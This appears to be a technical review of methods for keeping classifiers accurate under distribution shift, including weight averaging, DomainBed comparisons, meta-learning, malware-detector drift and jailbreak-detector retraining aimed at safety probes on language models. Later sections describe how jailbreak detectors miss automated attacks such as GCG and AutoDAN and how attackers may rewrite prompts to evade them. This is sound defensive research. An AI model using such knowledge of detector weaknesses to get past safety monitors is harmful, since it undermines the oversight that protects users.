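**SWAD** averages the network's weights from every step over a stretch of training. The stretch begins about when the loss on held-out source data stops falling and ends when it starts to rise. The weights at single steps move around the edges of a low-loss region, and their average tends to lie nearer the middle, where a small change in the data reduces accuracy less. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) use a simpler version that averages the weights from all the steps. They add that this pulls the network back towards its starting weights and works like combining the predictions of the models along the way.

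**Retraining only the last layer.** A network that relies on a shortcut may have learned the right features but give them too little weight in its last layer. The developer freezes the features and retrains the last layer on a small labelled set in which the shortcut does not predict the label. In the Colored MNIST example, colour would agree with the label half the time in this set. The ideal weight on colour is then ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, while the weight on shape is still 1.10. This method needs no penalty, but the developer has to know what the shortcut is and collect examples where it doesn't predict the label.

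An operator who cannot change the representation f can refit the head or train it with an invariance penalty. LP-FT, WiSE-FT and SWAD matter mainly to developers who fine-tune a whole network, such as a separate guard model. Training a probe on a frozen model does not distort the model's features.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reported the comparison that did most to lower expectations of IRM, which both researchers had helped develop. It introduced DomainBed, a common test with seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including standard training, IRM, several feature-matching methods such as CORAL, and one meta-learning method. Each domain of a dataset served in turn as the unseen test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for every algorithm and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training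 45,900 networks in total.

They also chose among the 20 settings using three measures: accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, accuracy on a training domain left out entirely, and accuracy on the test domain itself, which a real developer could not measure.

| Average accuracy (%) | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on a left-out training domain | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
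| Standard training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Lowest and highest of the nine | 65.5–67.2 | 61.1–64.7 | 68.2–69.4 |
| Colored MNIST only: standard training | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Colored MNIST only: IRM | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |

No method beat standard training by as much as a point on average, regardless of how settings were chosen. The way settings were chosen mattered more, changing the average accuracy of standard training by five points. Much of that difference comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, standard training averages 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7% under the three ways of choosing settings, a spread of two points.

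V-REx was not in this first release. *Vision Based Machine Learning Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2023) found that it outperformed the alternatives on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but the comparison was small, so it is weak evidence that V-REx is better in general.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed the strength of standard training to a larger network than earlier papers had used, strong data augmentation (random crops and colour changes) and careful tuning. They did not claim that no method could beat it. The result held for some years. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, still found no clear evidence that specialised algorithms beat standard training across the usual benchmarks.

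### What a better baseline changed

Teterwak and colleagues improved standard training further, without using domain labels in the loss. Their recipe, ERM++, trains for longer, retrains on the validation data once it has fixed the settings, starts from better pretrained weights, trains the head first and averages weights. They tested it on the five DomainBed datasets that remain after dropping the two artificial ones based on handwritten digits. With the same type of network as DomainBed, a ResNet-50, the average accuracies were:

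| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Against standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 64.2 | – |
| DANN | 62.6 | −1.6 |
| CORAL | 64.5 | +0.3 |
| SWAD | 66.9 | +2.7 |
| ERM++ | 68.9 | +4.7 |
| ERM++ without weight averaging | 65.9 | +1.7 |
| ERM++ without training the head first | 68.7 | +4.5 |

Weight averaging adds three points, more than any other part of the recipe. Training the head first adds only 0.2 points, perhaps because averaging already keeps the network near its starting weights. Averaging specialist models, each trained further on one domain, beat standard training by about two points, but did about two points worse than averaging weights from different training steps of a single model trained on all domains.

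The starting weights mattered even more for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. ERM++ averaged 65.3% when the transformer was pretrained on ImageNet, about 1.4 million labelled photographs. It averaged 76.9% when it started from CLIP and 78.6% when it started from DINOv2, which learned from 142 million unlabelled images. The 13-point gain from replacing ImageNet weights with DINOv2 weights was far larger than the gain from any penalty in the DomainBed comparison.

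### Tests on large pretrained models

By 2025, the largest pretrained models were already so accurate on some of these benchmarks that other methods had little room to improve on them. On PACS, DomainBed's fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached 85.7% with standard training. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reached 98.6% by training a linear classifier on features from a large CLIP model, using the pooled source domains. The paper's own method, which adds information about the domain, improved results only marginally, if at all, for the largest models.

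*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) compares several methods with linear probing, which trains only a linear head, across many networks. When the pretrained network was strong, competing methods often barely beat linear probing or did worse. These methods included MIRO, which adds a penalty to keep fine-tuned features close to the pretrained ones. The paper reports a clear advantage for its own method on every network, but others have not yet checked this result.

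Recent results for invariance penalties are mixed. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), IRM scores 81.1% on PACS, 2.7 points below standard training (83.8%). Fishr, a later penalty that makes the variance of the training gradients similar across domains, scores 85.5%, 1.7 points above standard training. These scores are far below the 98.6% that a linear head reached on large CLIP features, so they are weak evidence of whether Fishr would help with those features. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that DANN, a feature-matching method, made CLIP worse than ordinary fine-tuning did.

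Combining weights has worked better. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) trains models on different source domains and merges them. With a mid-sized CLIP model, it reports averages over the same five datasets of 70.3% without training, 74.3% with standard training and 79.0% with its own method. Merging may account for only part of the 4.7-point gain over standard training, because the method also adjusts the source models to reduce conflicts between them. A direct comparison of SWAD or WiSE-FT with head-only training on the largest models would be more useful, but none seems to have appeared.

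High scores on these benchmarks may also overstate how well large models handle new domains. Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images similar to CLIP's training data, and found near-duplicates of 7.5% to 9% of the test images they sampled from PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP models on natural photographs alone or on drawings and other renditions alone. The models' accuracy on the domain left out of training dropped to about the level of models trained on ImageNet. A language model was probably trained on plenty of film reviews and news, so a probe may transfer well between those, but the model has had less chance to learn about a jailbreak invented after its training ended.

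### Did the benchmarks test the right shift?

IRM and V-REx are meant for cases where a shortcut works in training and fails or reverses later. Switching from photographs of dogs to sketches changes how the images look, but it doesn't necessarily make a helpful shortcut harmful. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets where the domain affects how images map to labels. *Spawrious* (2023) introduced a new benchmark partly for this reason.

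Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, turn the objection into a test. If a benchmark contains a harmful shortcut, models that rely on it should do better on the source and worse on the target. In the Colored MNIST example, the colour rule scores 85% on the source and 10% on the target, while the shape rule scores 75% on both. On most popular benchmarks, however, models that are more accurate on the source are also more accurate on the target. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks cannot show whether removing shortcuts helps. Stanford HAI's article about the paper, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), reports that the team also found spurious correlations in Civil Comments, so the problem affects text as well as images.

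Averages can also hide harmful shortcuts. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a search procedure to find groups of related test examples on which higher source accuracy goes with lower target accuracy. Some of these groups contain more than half of the test set. Because the procedure looks for this pattern, the size of the groups is a biased estimate of how common the problem is, but the finding still makes a good average weaker evidence that there are no shortcuts.

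The objection is therefore sound as a criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the penalties work when the right shift is present. DomainBed's Colored MNIST results test this directly. IRM scored 70.2% and standard training 58.5% when settings were chosen on the test domain, but the gain vanished when they were chosen on the training domains.

The two rules from the worked example show why. On held-out training data, the colour rule is 85% accurate and the shape rule 75%, so a developer who picks λ by validation accuracy will pick a value that leaves the shortcut in place. Holding out one of the two training domains for validation does not help, because the colour rule is more accurate in both. The developer needs some labelled data in which the shortcut fails, and could also use that data to retrain the last layer.

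More varied training domains also help under drift, but they help standard training as well. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added a domain to Colored MNIST and compared the accuracy of several methods on the domain where the link between colour and label is reversed. When colour in the added domain agreed with the label 70% of the time, accuracy on the reversed domain stayed far below accuracy on the other domains. When colour agreed with the label only 20% of the time, so that the added domain was also reversed, the gap nearly closed for the baseline methods too.

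The ideal weights explain both outcomes. Adding the 70% domain lowers colour's average agreement from 85% to 80%, but colour still has a larger weight (1.39) than shape (1.10). Adding the 20% domain instead lowers the average to 63%. Colour's weight then drops to 0.55, below shape's, so standard training follows shape and is right 75% of the time in every domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues argued more generally that once the training domains cover the range of possible domains, standard training should do as well as IRM.

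IRM could therefore be worth using when a shortcut's correlation with the label differs enough in strength between training domains to expose it, but has the same direction in all of them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) varied how much the strength of a shortcut differed between training environments. When it did not differ, accuracy on the worst-performing group stayed low regardless of the amount of data. As the differences grew, IRM and standard training both improved, but IRM improved more. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) calls the usual requirement of sufficient and diverse training domains impractical, so developers may not be able to count on such conditions.

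Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. No one seems to have published the relevant experiment for a probe on a language model's activations. That experiment would train a linear head on several platforms with and without an IRM penalty, choose the penalty's weight λ without target labels, and compare both heads with one refitted on a few hundred balanced examples.

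## Does meta-learning help?

Meta-learning simulates change during training to prepare the classifier for a new task or domain. The best-known methods beat standard training by a few points in the papers that introduced them. That lead mostly disappeared when methods were compared under the same conditions in DomainBed, except on one artificial dataset where the labelling rule can be inferred from unlabelled inputs. Hardly any of the evidence concerns text, and the main 2026 studies of frozen probes did not try meta-learning.

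### One step of MAML by hand

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) looks for starting weights from which a few steps of ordinary training solve a new task. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, describe two nested updates. The inner update takes a training step on each task i, always from the same starting weights θ:

θᵢ′ = θ − α × (gradient of Lᵢ at θ).

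The outer update changes θ itself so as to lower the losses that remain after those steps:

θ ← θ − β × (gradient, with respect to θ, of Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)).

Take a model with one parameter that predicts θx, with a loss of ½(θx − y)². In task A, x is always 1 and the right answer is 0, so the best θ is 0. In task B, x is always 2 and the right answer is 2, so the best θ is 1. Let α be 0.2 and β be 0.5, and start at θ = 0.5:

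| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at θ = 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| θ′ after the inner step | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Gradient at θ′ | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Change in θ′ per unit change in θ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.32 | −0.08 |

The products add up to 0.24, so the outer update moves θ from 0.5 to 0.38. Further rounds take it to 0.2, while standard training on both tasks settles at 0.8. Without adaptation, the total loss is 1.30 at θ = 0.2 and 0.40 at θ = 0.8. One inner step reduces these losses to 0.064 and 0.208, which makes 0.2 the better starting point. MAML settles near task A's solution because an inner step covers only a fifth of the distance to it, but four fifths of the distance to task B's.

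MAML needs a lot of compute because the fourth row of the table requires a gradient through a gradient. Finn and colleagues also try a version that leaves this row out and needs less compute. In the example, that version would stay at 0.5, because 0.4 and −0.4 cancel.

MAML's inner step uses labels. After an input shift, the operator therefore has to label some target texts before MAML is of any use.

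### Holding out a domain at every step

MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalisation) needs no target data. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, split the training domains into two groups at every step. If F is the loss on the first group and G the loss on the second, MLDG minimises

F(θ) + β × G(θ − α × F′(θ)).

A step that lowers the loss on the first group should thus also lower it on domains that the step did not use. For small α, the objective is approximately

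F(θ) + β × G(θ) − αβ × F′(θ)·G′(θ).

The last term favours weights at which the two gradients point the same way. In the example above, the gradients at θ = 0.5 are 0.5 and −2. Their product is negative, which means that a step that helps one task hurts the other.

Agreement between training domains does not rule out a shortcut. In the Colored MNIST example, increasing the weight on colour from zero lowers the loss in both training domains, so the gradients agree and MLDG does not discourage the model from using colour.

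Li and colleagues tested MLDG on PACS using AlexNet, an image network from 2012. They trained on three of the dataset's four styles and tested on the fourth. MLDG averaged 70.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for standard training. The largest gain was on sketches, where accuracy rose from 53.1% to 59.0%. Setting α to zero, which removes the simulated shift but keeps everything else, gave an average of 67.9%, so most of the gain came from the meta-learning step.

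The gain did not survive a stronger baseline. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included MLDG in the first release of DomainBed:

| Accuracy (%) | Standard training | MLDG |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, Li and colleagues, AlexNet | 67.2 | 70.0 |
| PACS, DomainBed, ResNet-50 | 85.7 | 84.8 |
| Seven datasets, settings chosen on training domains | 67.0 | 66.8 |
| Seven datasets, settings chosen on a left-out training domain | 63.8 | 64.2 |
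| Seven datasets, settings chosen on the test domain | 68.9 | 69.1 |
| Colored MNIST only, settings chosen on training domains | 52.0 | 51.6 |

On PACS, the larger network and more careful training added 18 points to the baseline, far more than MLDG had added to the old baseline. MLDG led on DomainNet by 0.6 to 1.3 points under all three ways of choosing settings. This small advantage may be real, but MLDG lost about as much on other datasets.

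### Adapting from an unlabelled batch

Adaptive risk minimisation (ARM) lets a classifier adapt after deployment without labels. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a handwritten character that could be a "2" or an "a", depending on who wrote it. No fixed classifier can get both cases right, but one that also receives 50 unlabelled characters by the same writer can infer the writer's habits.

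In each training step, ARM draws a batch from a single group, such as one writer. An adaptation procedure adjusts the model using only the inputs, and the adjusted model then classifies those same inputs. The labels enter only at the end, when the loss updates the model and any learned part of the adaptation procedure together. Zhang and colleagues propose three versions:

- ARM-CML uses a second network to turn each input into a vector. The average of these vectors over the batch becomes an extra input to the classifier.
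- ARM-BN works like BN-adapt, but also recomputes the normalisation statistics during training, on batches from one group at a time.
- ARM-LL learns a loss function that needs no labels, and takes one gradient step on it.

They tested the methods on new writers, on rotated digits and on images with new kinds of corruption. The table gives average accuracy, followed by accuracy on the worst group:

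| Accuracy (%), average / worst group | New writers | Rotated digits | Corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.1 / 62.9 | 93.6 / 74.3 | 69.8 / 49.6 |
| BN-adapt, no meta-learning | 81.1 / 66.9 | 93.9 / 75.1 | 79.4 / 62.5 |
| ARM-BN | 85.7 / 72.6 | 95.3 / 82.8 | 80.9 / 71.1 |
| ARM-CML, but trained on mixed batches | 81.5 / 64.4 | 94.2 / 78.2 | 68.2 / 47.8 |
| ARM-CML | 85.7 / 67.8 | 96.7 / 88.7 | 79.2 / 67.7 |

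The second and fourth rows are the important controls. On new writers, recomputing the statistics added only one point of average accuracy, and meta-learning added another 4.6. On corrupted images, recomputing the statistics added 9.6 points and meta-learning another 1.5. ARM-CML lost most or all of its advantage when its training batches mixed several groups, so each batch needs to come from a single group.

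Results on DomainBed were less favourable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz again found that none of the fourteen algorithms in the benchmark's 2021 version, including ARM, beat standard training by more than a point on average. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reprints the scores for six of the seven datasets, on which ARM averages 71.2%. Standard training averaged 71.3% on the same six in the first release. ARM was about four points ahead on Colored MNIST (56.2% against 52.0%) but averaged about one point behind on the other five. Small differences mean little because the two methods' scores come from different releases.

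The Colored MNIST result makes sense because an unlabelled batch carries information about how colour relates to the label. When colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of images, colour and shape point to the same label in 65% or 70% of them, respectively. In the reversed domain, they do so in only 30%. A batch of 50 images is usually enough to tell the reversed domain from the other two. But a model trained only on those two still has to extrapolate to the reversed domain, which may be why the gain was modest.

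Zhang and colleagues object that most of DomainBed is the wrong test for ARM. DomainBed's datasets have three to six domains, whereas the datasets they use have tens or hundreds of groups, and a meta-learner treats each group as a single training example. The labelling rule also stays the same between domains in most of DomainBed, which leaves little to adapt to. Both points are fair, though they also limit where ARM can help. A moderation team may have hundreds of communities to train on, each with its own slang, but it would still need new labels after the rules changed.

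A change in class proportions is another danger. Zhang and colleagues note that if all the examples in each training group share a label, the model can learn to output one label per batch. A safety classifier trained on batches that are each entirely benign or entirely harmful could learn to do the same, and would then misclassify the rare harmful prompt in ordinary traffic.

### Predicting next year's classifier

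If drift follows a trend, a developer can try to extrapolate it. *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (Bai, Ling and Zhao, 2022) introduced DRAIN, which learns how a classifier's weights change over time. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, generates the classifier's weights for the first period. DRAIN trains this network so that the weights classify that period's labelled data well, then feeds them back in to generate weights for the next period. After the last labelled period, the network runs one more step to generate weights for the following period without using any data from it.

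| Error (%) in the next period | Rotating artificial data | Electricity demand | Popularity of online news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training on all periods | 22.4 | 23.0 | 33.8 |
| Training on the last period only | 14.9 | 25.8 | 36.0 |
| DRAIN | 3.2 | 12.7 | 38.3 |

DRAIN did best where the drift was regular, as in the artificial data, where the classes and the boundary between them rotate steadily. On news popularity, it was the worst of the seven methods compared, which Bai and colleagues attribute to the absence of strong drift. They also give a theorem that DRAIN's error is always below that of the two baselines, so the news data must violate the theorem's assumptions. For the classification tasks, they took the baselines' results from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the methods.

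Some changes in moderation may be regular enough for DRAIN, such as a slur that becomes more common each month, but a newly invented jailbreak does not continue a trend. DRAIN also needs labels for every past period, and an operator who has these can often label some recent texts too.

### Fast adaptation or good features?

MAML is supposed to produce weights that adapt quickly. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) tested this by freezing layers during the inner update and comparing the network's internal representations before and after it. The features hardly changed, and most of MAML's success came from features that already suited the new tasks. The paper therefore proposes a simpler method, ANIL, which adapts only the last layer in the inner update. According to *Meta-ticket* (2022), ANIL performs about as well as MAML on the usual few-shot benchmarks, where a model must learn new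 classes from a handful of labelled images.

If accuracy on new tasks depends mostly on the features, ordinary training may be enough to produce them. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained an embedding model in the standard way on the same data that meta-learners use, then fitted a linear classifier to its vectors for each new task. This outperformed the best meta-learning methods of the time.

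Both results concern new classes in familiar kinds of images, and feature reuse may work less well when the inputs change too. *Meta-ticket* points to BOIL, a variant that, unlike ANIL, adapts the features and freezes the last layer. BOIL beat both MAML and ANIL when the new tasks came from a different dataset. *Benchmarking for Practice* (2025), which classifies crops from time series, also found that in every comparison on its 20-example tasks, adapting the whole network gave higher accuracy than adapting only the last layer. ANIL had no advantage even when only the last layer was adapted.

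Meta-learning seems to help less as models grow. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) found that meta-learning usually matched or beat ordinary deep learning, except when the network and the training set were large. Smaller networks also needed fewer rounds of fine-tuning after meta-learning, while results for larger ones were mixed. As an earlier section described, a linear head on features from a large CLIP model reached 98.6% on PACS, which leaves MLDG almost no room to improve accuracy. Neither comparison involves text, so they are only indirect evidence about probes on language models.

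With a linear probe on a frozen model, the features are fixed, so MAML can only choose the probe's starting weights. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, and training to convergence reaches it from any starting point. MAML could therefore help only an operator with so few labels that stopping training early works better than running it to convergence.

### Could each model version be a task?

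Representation change fits the meta-learning set-up well because each version of the language model is a task, and the same labelled texts can be used for every version. A developer could train a probe on many versions in the hope that it would work on the next one.

The main studies of frozen probes trained each probe on a single version, so they did not test this and provide no evidence on whether it helps. Other studies may have tested it.

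MAML suits the problem least because it reduces the number of labels needed, and an operator who kept the old training texts already has plenty of labels. MLDG and ARM would be more useful to someone who no longer has those texts, or who needs the probe to work immediately after an update.

Meta-learning would first have to beat an ordinary probe fitted to the pooled activations of several model versions. For a rough estimate of what pooling could achieve, suppose the direction from benign to harmful prompts differs by 35 degrees between any two versions, as it did between a base model and its distilled version in Tsatsos's Llama example. Suppose also that each version departs from a shared direction independently of the others. A probe trained on one version would then capture 82% of the distance between the classes on another. A probe trained on five versions would capture 89%, and adding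 more versions could raise this to at most about 91%. If a fresh probe has an AUROC of 0.93, the AUROC on a new version would be about 0.89 with one training version, 0.90 with five, and 0.91 at the limit. Pooling could therefore recover up to half of the loss in AUROC. It would recover less if each update moved the direction further from where it started.

ARM could address the threshold, which real updates disturb more than the ranking. In its simplest linear form, the probe receives the average activation of recent traffic as an extra input:

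score = σ(w·z + v·m + b),

where m is that average and v is a second set of learned weights. The term v·m is the same for every text in the batch, so it leaves the ranking alone and acts as a threshold that moves with the traffic. The difficulty is that m also moves when harmful prompts become more common. The training batches would have to vary both the model version and the share of harmful prompts, so that v could learn to respond only to the first. If an update moves the average in the same direction as a wave of attacks would, no choice of v can separate the two.

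A convincing test would have to meet several conditions:

- **Many distinct versions.** ARM's own experiments used between 14 and 262 training groups, while Shire and Kim tested 16 public updates in all, spread over several model families. Successive checkpoints of one model add little, because probe directions barely move after supervised fine-tuning. A developer could train dozens of LoRA adapters cheaply, provided that their training data differed enough.
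- **Held-out updates of a different kind.** Zhang and colleagues trained on some types of image corruption and tested mostly on others. The equivalent here would be to train on quantised models and general-purpose adapters, and to test on safety training, distillation or a full new release. Holding out one more adapter of a familiar type would show much less.
- **The same layer and vector length throughout.**
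- **Results at the frozen threshold.** AUROC alone would miss a jump in false alarms.
- **Cheap alternatives in the same table.** These are the pooled probe, a probe refitted on the new version, and the old probe with a threshold reset on stored benign prompts.

Such a test would need little computation beyond training the adapters. Running 3,000 labelled prompts through 60 versions takes 180,000 passes, and fitting a linear probe to the stored activations adds little computation.

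## What has kept security classifiers accurate as their inputs change?

Retraining on newly labelled inputs has the best record so far. A security team can train only on past inputs, while attackers keep changing their methods to avoid detection. Under these conditions, invariance penalties and similar training methods have rarely beaten standard training. In one study, where attacks changed slowly, retraining without new labels matched retraining with them. The studies below use anything from no new labels to a label for every input, so their accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many labels each used.

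### Training on the past, testing on the future

Most benchmarks in the earlier sections test classifiers on data from new places or in new styles. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) splits data by date instead, so that every training example is older than every test example. Its six tasks are to predict gender from American yearbook photos, land use from satellite images, readmission and death from hospital records, a news story's topic from its headline, and a preprint's field from its title. *Wild-Time* includes only datasets on which accuracy falls over time, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such losses are.

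Yao and colleagues treated overlapping windows of time as the domains for IRM and CORAL. They also tried continual learning, which trains on one period after another. Its simplest form is ordinary fine-tuning, and a variant called EWC also penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier periods.

| Accuracy (%), or AUROC × 100 for deaths | Yearbook | Satellite | Readmission | Deaths | Headlines | Preprints |
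|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, tested on the training years | 98.0 | 58.1 | 73.0 | 90.9 | 79.4 | 53.8 |
| Standard training, tested on later years | 79.5 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 45.9 |
| IRM, later years | 80.5 | 45.0 | 56.5 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 35.8 |
| CORAL, later years | 77.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 | 78.0 | 70.1 | 42.3 |
| Fine-tuning in date order, later years | 82.0 | 44.3 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 50.3 |
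| EWC, later years | 80.1 | 44.0 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 |
| Weight averaging, later years | 84.3 | 54.1 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 44.4 |

Yao and colleagues tuned every method on held-out data from the training years and gave none of them labels from the later years. Standard training lost 4 to 18.5 points, and no other method consistently recovered the loss. On headlines, where the loss was nine points, the eleven methods they tried all scored within 1.8 points of each other. Two self-supervised methods, which learn features from images without labels, scored about a point below standard training on the yearbook photos and nine points below it on the satellite images.

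In the table, CORAL scores five points higher than standard training at predicting deaths, but standard training's score had a standard deviation of nine points over three runs, so the difference may be due to chance. The 4.4-point gain from training in date order on preprint titles looks more reliable. Yao and colleagues explain that this order biases a model towards the most recent periods, which helps if drift is gradual. Training in date order needs no new labels, but the same bias lowered the score by ten points on satellite images.

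### Why random splits make malware detectors look good

Malware detection has a much longer record than jailbreak detection. Published detectors for Android malware reached F1 scores of up to 0.99, where F1 combines the true-positive rate with precision, the share of flagged apps that really are malware. But Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argue in *TESSERACT* that two kinds of bias commonly inflate such results. They built a framework that removes both and used it to re-examine three detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

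Temporal bias comes from ignoring dates when splitting data into training and test sets. Suppose a new malware family appears in June and its makers release 1,000 slightly different copies. A random 80/20 split puts about 800 of them in the training set, so the detector can easily recognise the other 200 in the test set. A detector deployed in May would have had no copies to learn from.

Spatial bias comes from testing on an unrealistic share of malware. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% has an F1 of 0.94 if half the test apps are malware, 0.90 if 10% are, and 0.62 if 1% are.

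With the dates in order, detectors decline steeply. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained four kinds of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for a first test, and gave them no labels after that. The results for LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, are typical:

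| | Held-back months of 2013–2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Malware missed | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| False-positive rate | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| AUROC | 0.996 | 0.741 | 0.780 |

False alarms became rarer, but the detector went from missing almost no malware to missing most of it. A team that judged it by complaints about blocked apps would have thought it was improving. AUROC also fell by more than 0.2, so no new threshold could restore the original performance. Shire and Kim found a different problem after model updates, where the ranking stayed intact and only the threshold was wrong.

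The size of the drop depends on the dataset. F1 varied a lot between years, with a standard deviation of about 28 points, and some years contain little malware, which lowers F1 without changing the share of malware missed. On an older dataset, API Graph, LightGBM trained on apps from 2012 had an F1 of 0.86 on apps from 2013 and still had 0.68 on apps from 2015 to 2018.

### Choosing which apps to label

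Since analysts cannot label every new app, active learning selects the ones whose labels would improve the classifier most. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) combines this with a contrastive encoder, which turns each app into a vector and is trained to move similar apps closer together. Analysts label whether each selected app is malware and which family it belongs to, and the encoder learns from both labels.

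The representation also determines which apps count as uncertain. The system compares an app's predicted label with the true labels of nearby training apps in the embedding. If it predicts "benign" for an app that lies among known malware, it sends the app to the analyst. The classifier's confidence could be misleading, because a new kind of malware may land far from the decision boundary and get a confident but wrong score.

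*The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) describes the monthly schedule. At the end of each month, the system selects that month's most uncertain apps for labelling, up to a fixed budget. It adds them to the training data, continues training from the existing weights, and classifies the next month's apps. The method needs new labels every month, and each takes more work than a verdict of malicious or benign because the analyst also has to identify the malware family.

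A regular supply of new labels does not guarantee steady accuracy. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of Pendlebury and colleagues' study, concludes that classifiers may not stay consistent over time even with retraining. Training only on recent data can also make a detector stop recognising older malware that is still in circulation. Haque and colleagues cite earlier work in which methods that replay stored old samples performed better on this problem than others.

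### Can a jailbreak detector label its own training data?

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a language model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated between February and December 2023. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the first month's prompts to detect jailbreaks, and did not retrain it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

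They compared this fixed detector with two that they retrained every week on all the data so far. One received a human label for every prompt, an average of about 540 a week. The other used self-training, so after the first month it labelled each week's new prompts itself, with no human labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks and both retrained ones caught 99.7%.

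That is a remarkable result for a method with no labelling cost, but it depended on the set-up:

| Jailbreaks caught at a 1% false-positive rate | No retraining | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human labels after the first training set | None | None | About 540 a week |
| Whole 3B model, first month labelled | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Whole 3B model, first week labelled | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
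| TinyLlama, a smaller model, first month labelled | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Head on a frozen 3B model, first month labelled | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

The last row matters most for probes because it is the only one where the representation stays fixed. Self-training made this detector slightly worse than no retraining. With human labels, it caught 99.9% of jailbreaks, as many as any other detector in the table. The frozen model's vectors evidently still separated the new jailbreaks from benign prompts, and the head only needed correct labels for them. Piet and colleagues ran this comparison once, so the loss of 0.8 points from self-training could be chance, but the gain of 3.5 points from human labels is less likely to be.

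Less frequent retraining made self-training worse. Starting from one labelled week, the detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly and 96.3% when retrained every two months, compared with 98.0% without any retraining. Training only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about also reduced detection, from 99.8% to 97.8%. Active learning picks uncertain inputs too, but an analyst labels them. In self-training, the detector labels them itself, and they are the inputs it is most likely to get wrong.

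The dataset probably favours self-training. Piet and colleagues built about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from only 76 texts on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. They drew ten texts a day at random, favouring those that were more popular or rising faster, and attached a different harmful request to each. A detector that recognises a text once will therefore receive many near-copies of it, and its own labels for them will usually be right. In real traffic, attackers may also rewrite a prompt until it gets past the detector, but the study does not include such attacks.

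Self-training gave little protection against kinds of attack that were absent from the data. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on prompts from GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods that search for text that defeats a model's refusals. It caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. If such attacks had arrived during the ten months, the detector would have labelled most of them benign and trained on those wrong labels.

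For this case, the paper proposes a separate monitor that needs no labelled training data. It checks only prompts that drew a harmful answer. A language model cuts the harmful request out of the prompt, and the monitor replaces it with ten other harmful requests, each of a different type. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the remaining text is a working jailbreak, whatever it looks like. The monitor caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts.

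On the main dataset it was less accurate than the self-trained detector. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 81.5% of all jailbreaks and 95.9% of those that had produced a harmful answer. It also acts only after the model has answered. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using it to find new attacks for analysts, who could then add labelled examples to the detector's training data.

### Probes that meet much longer prompts

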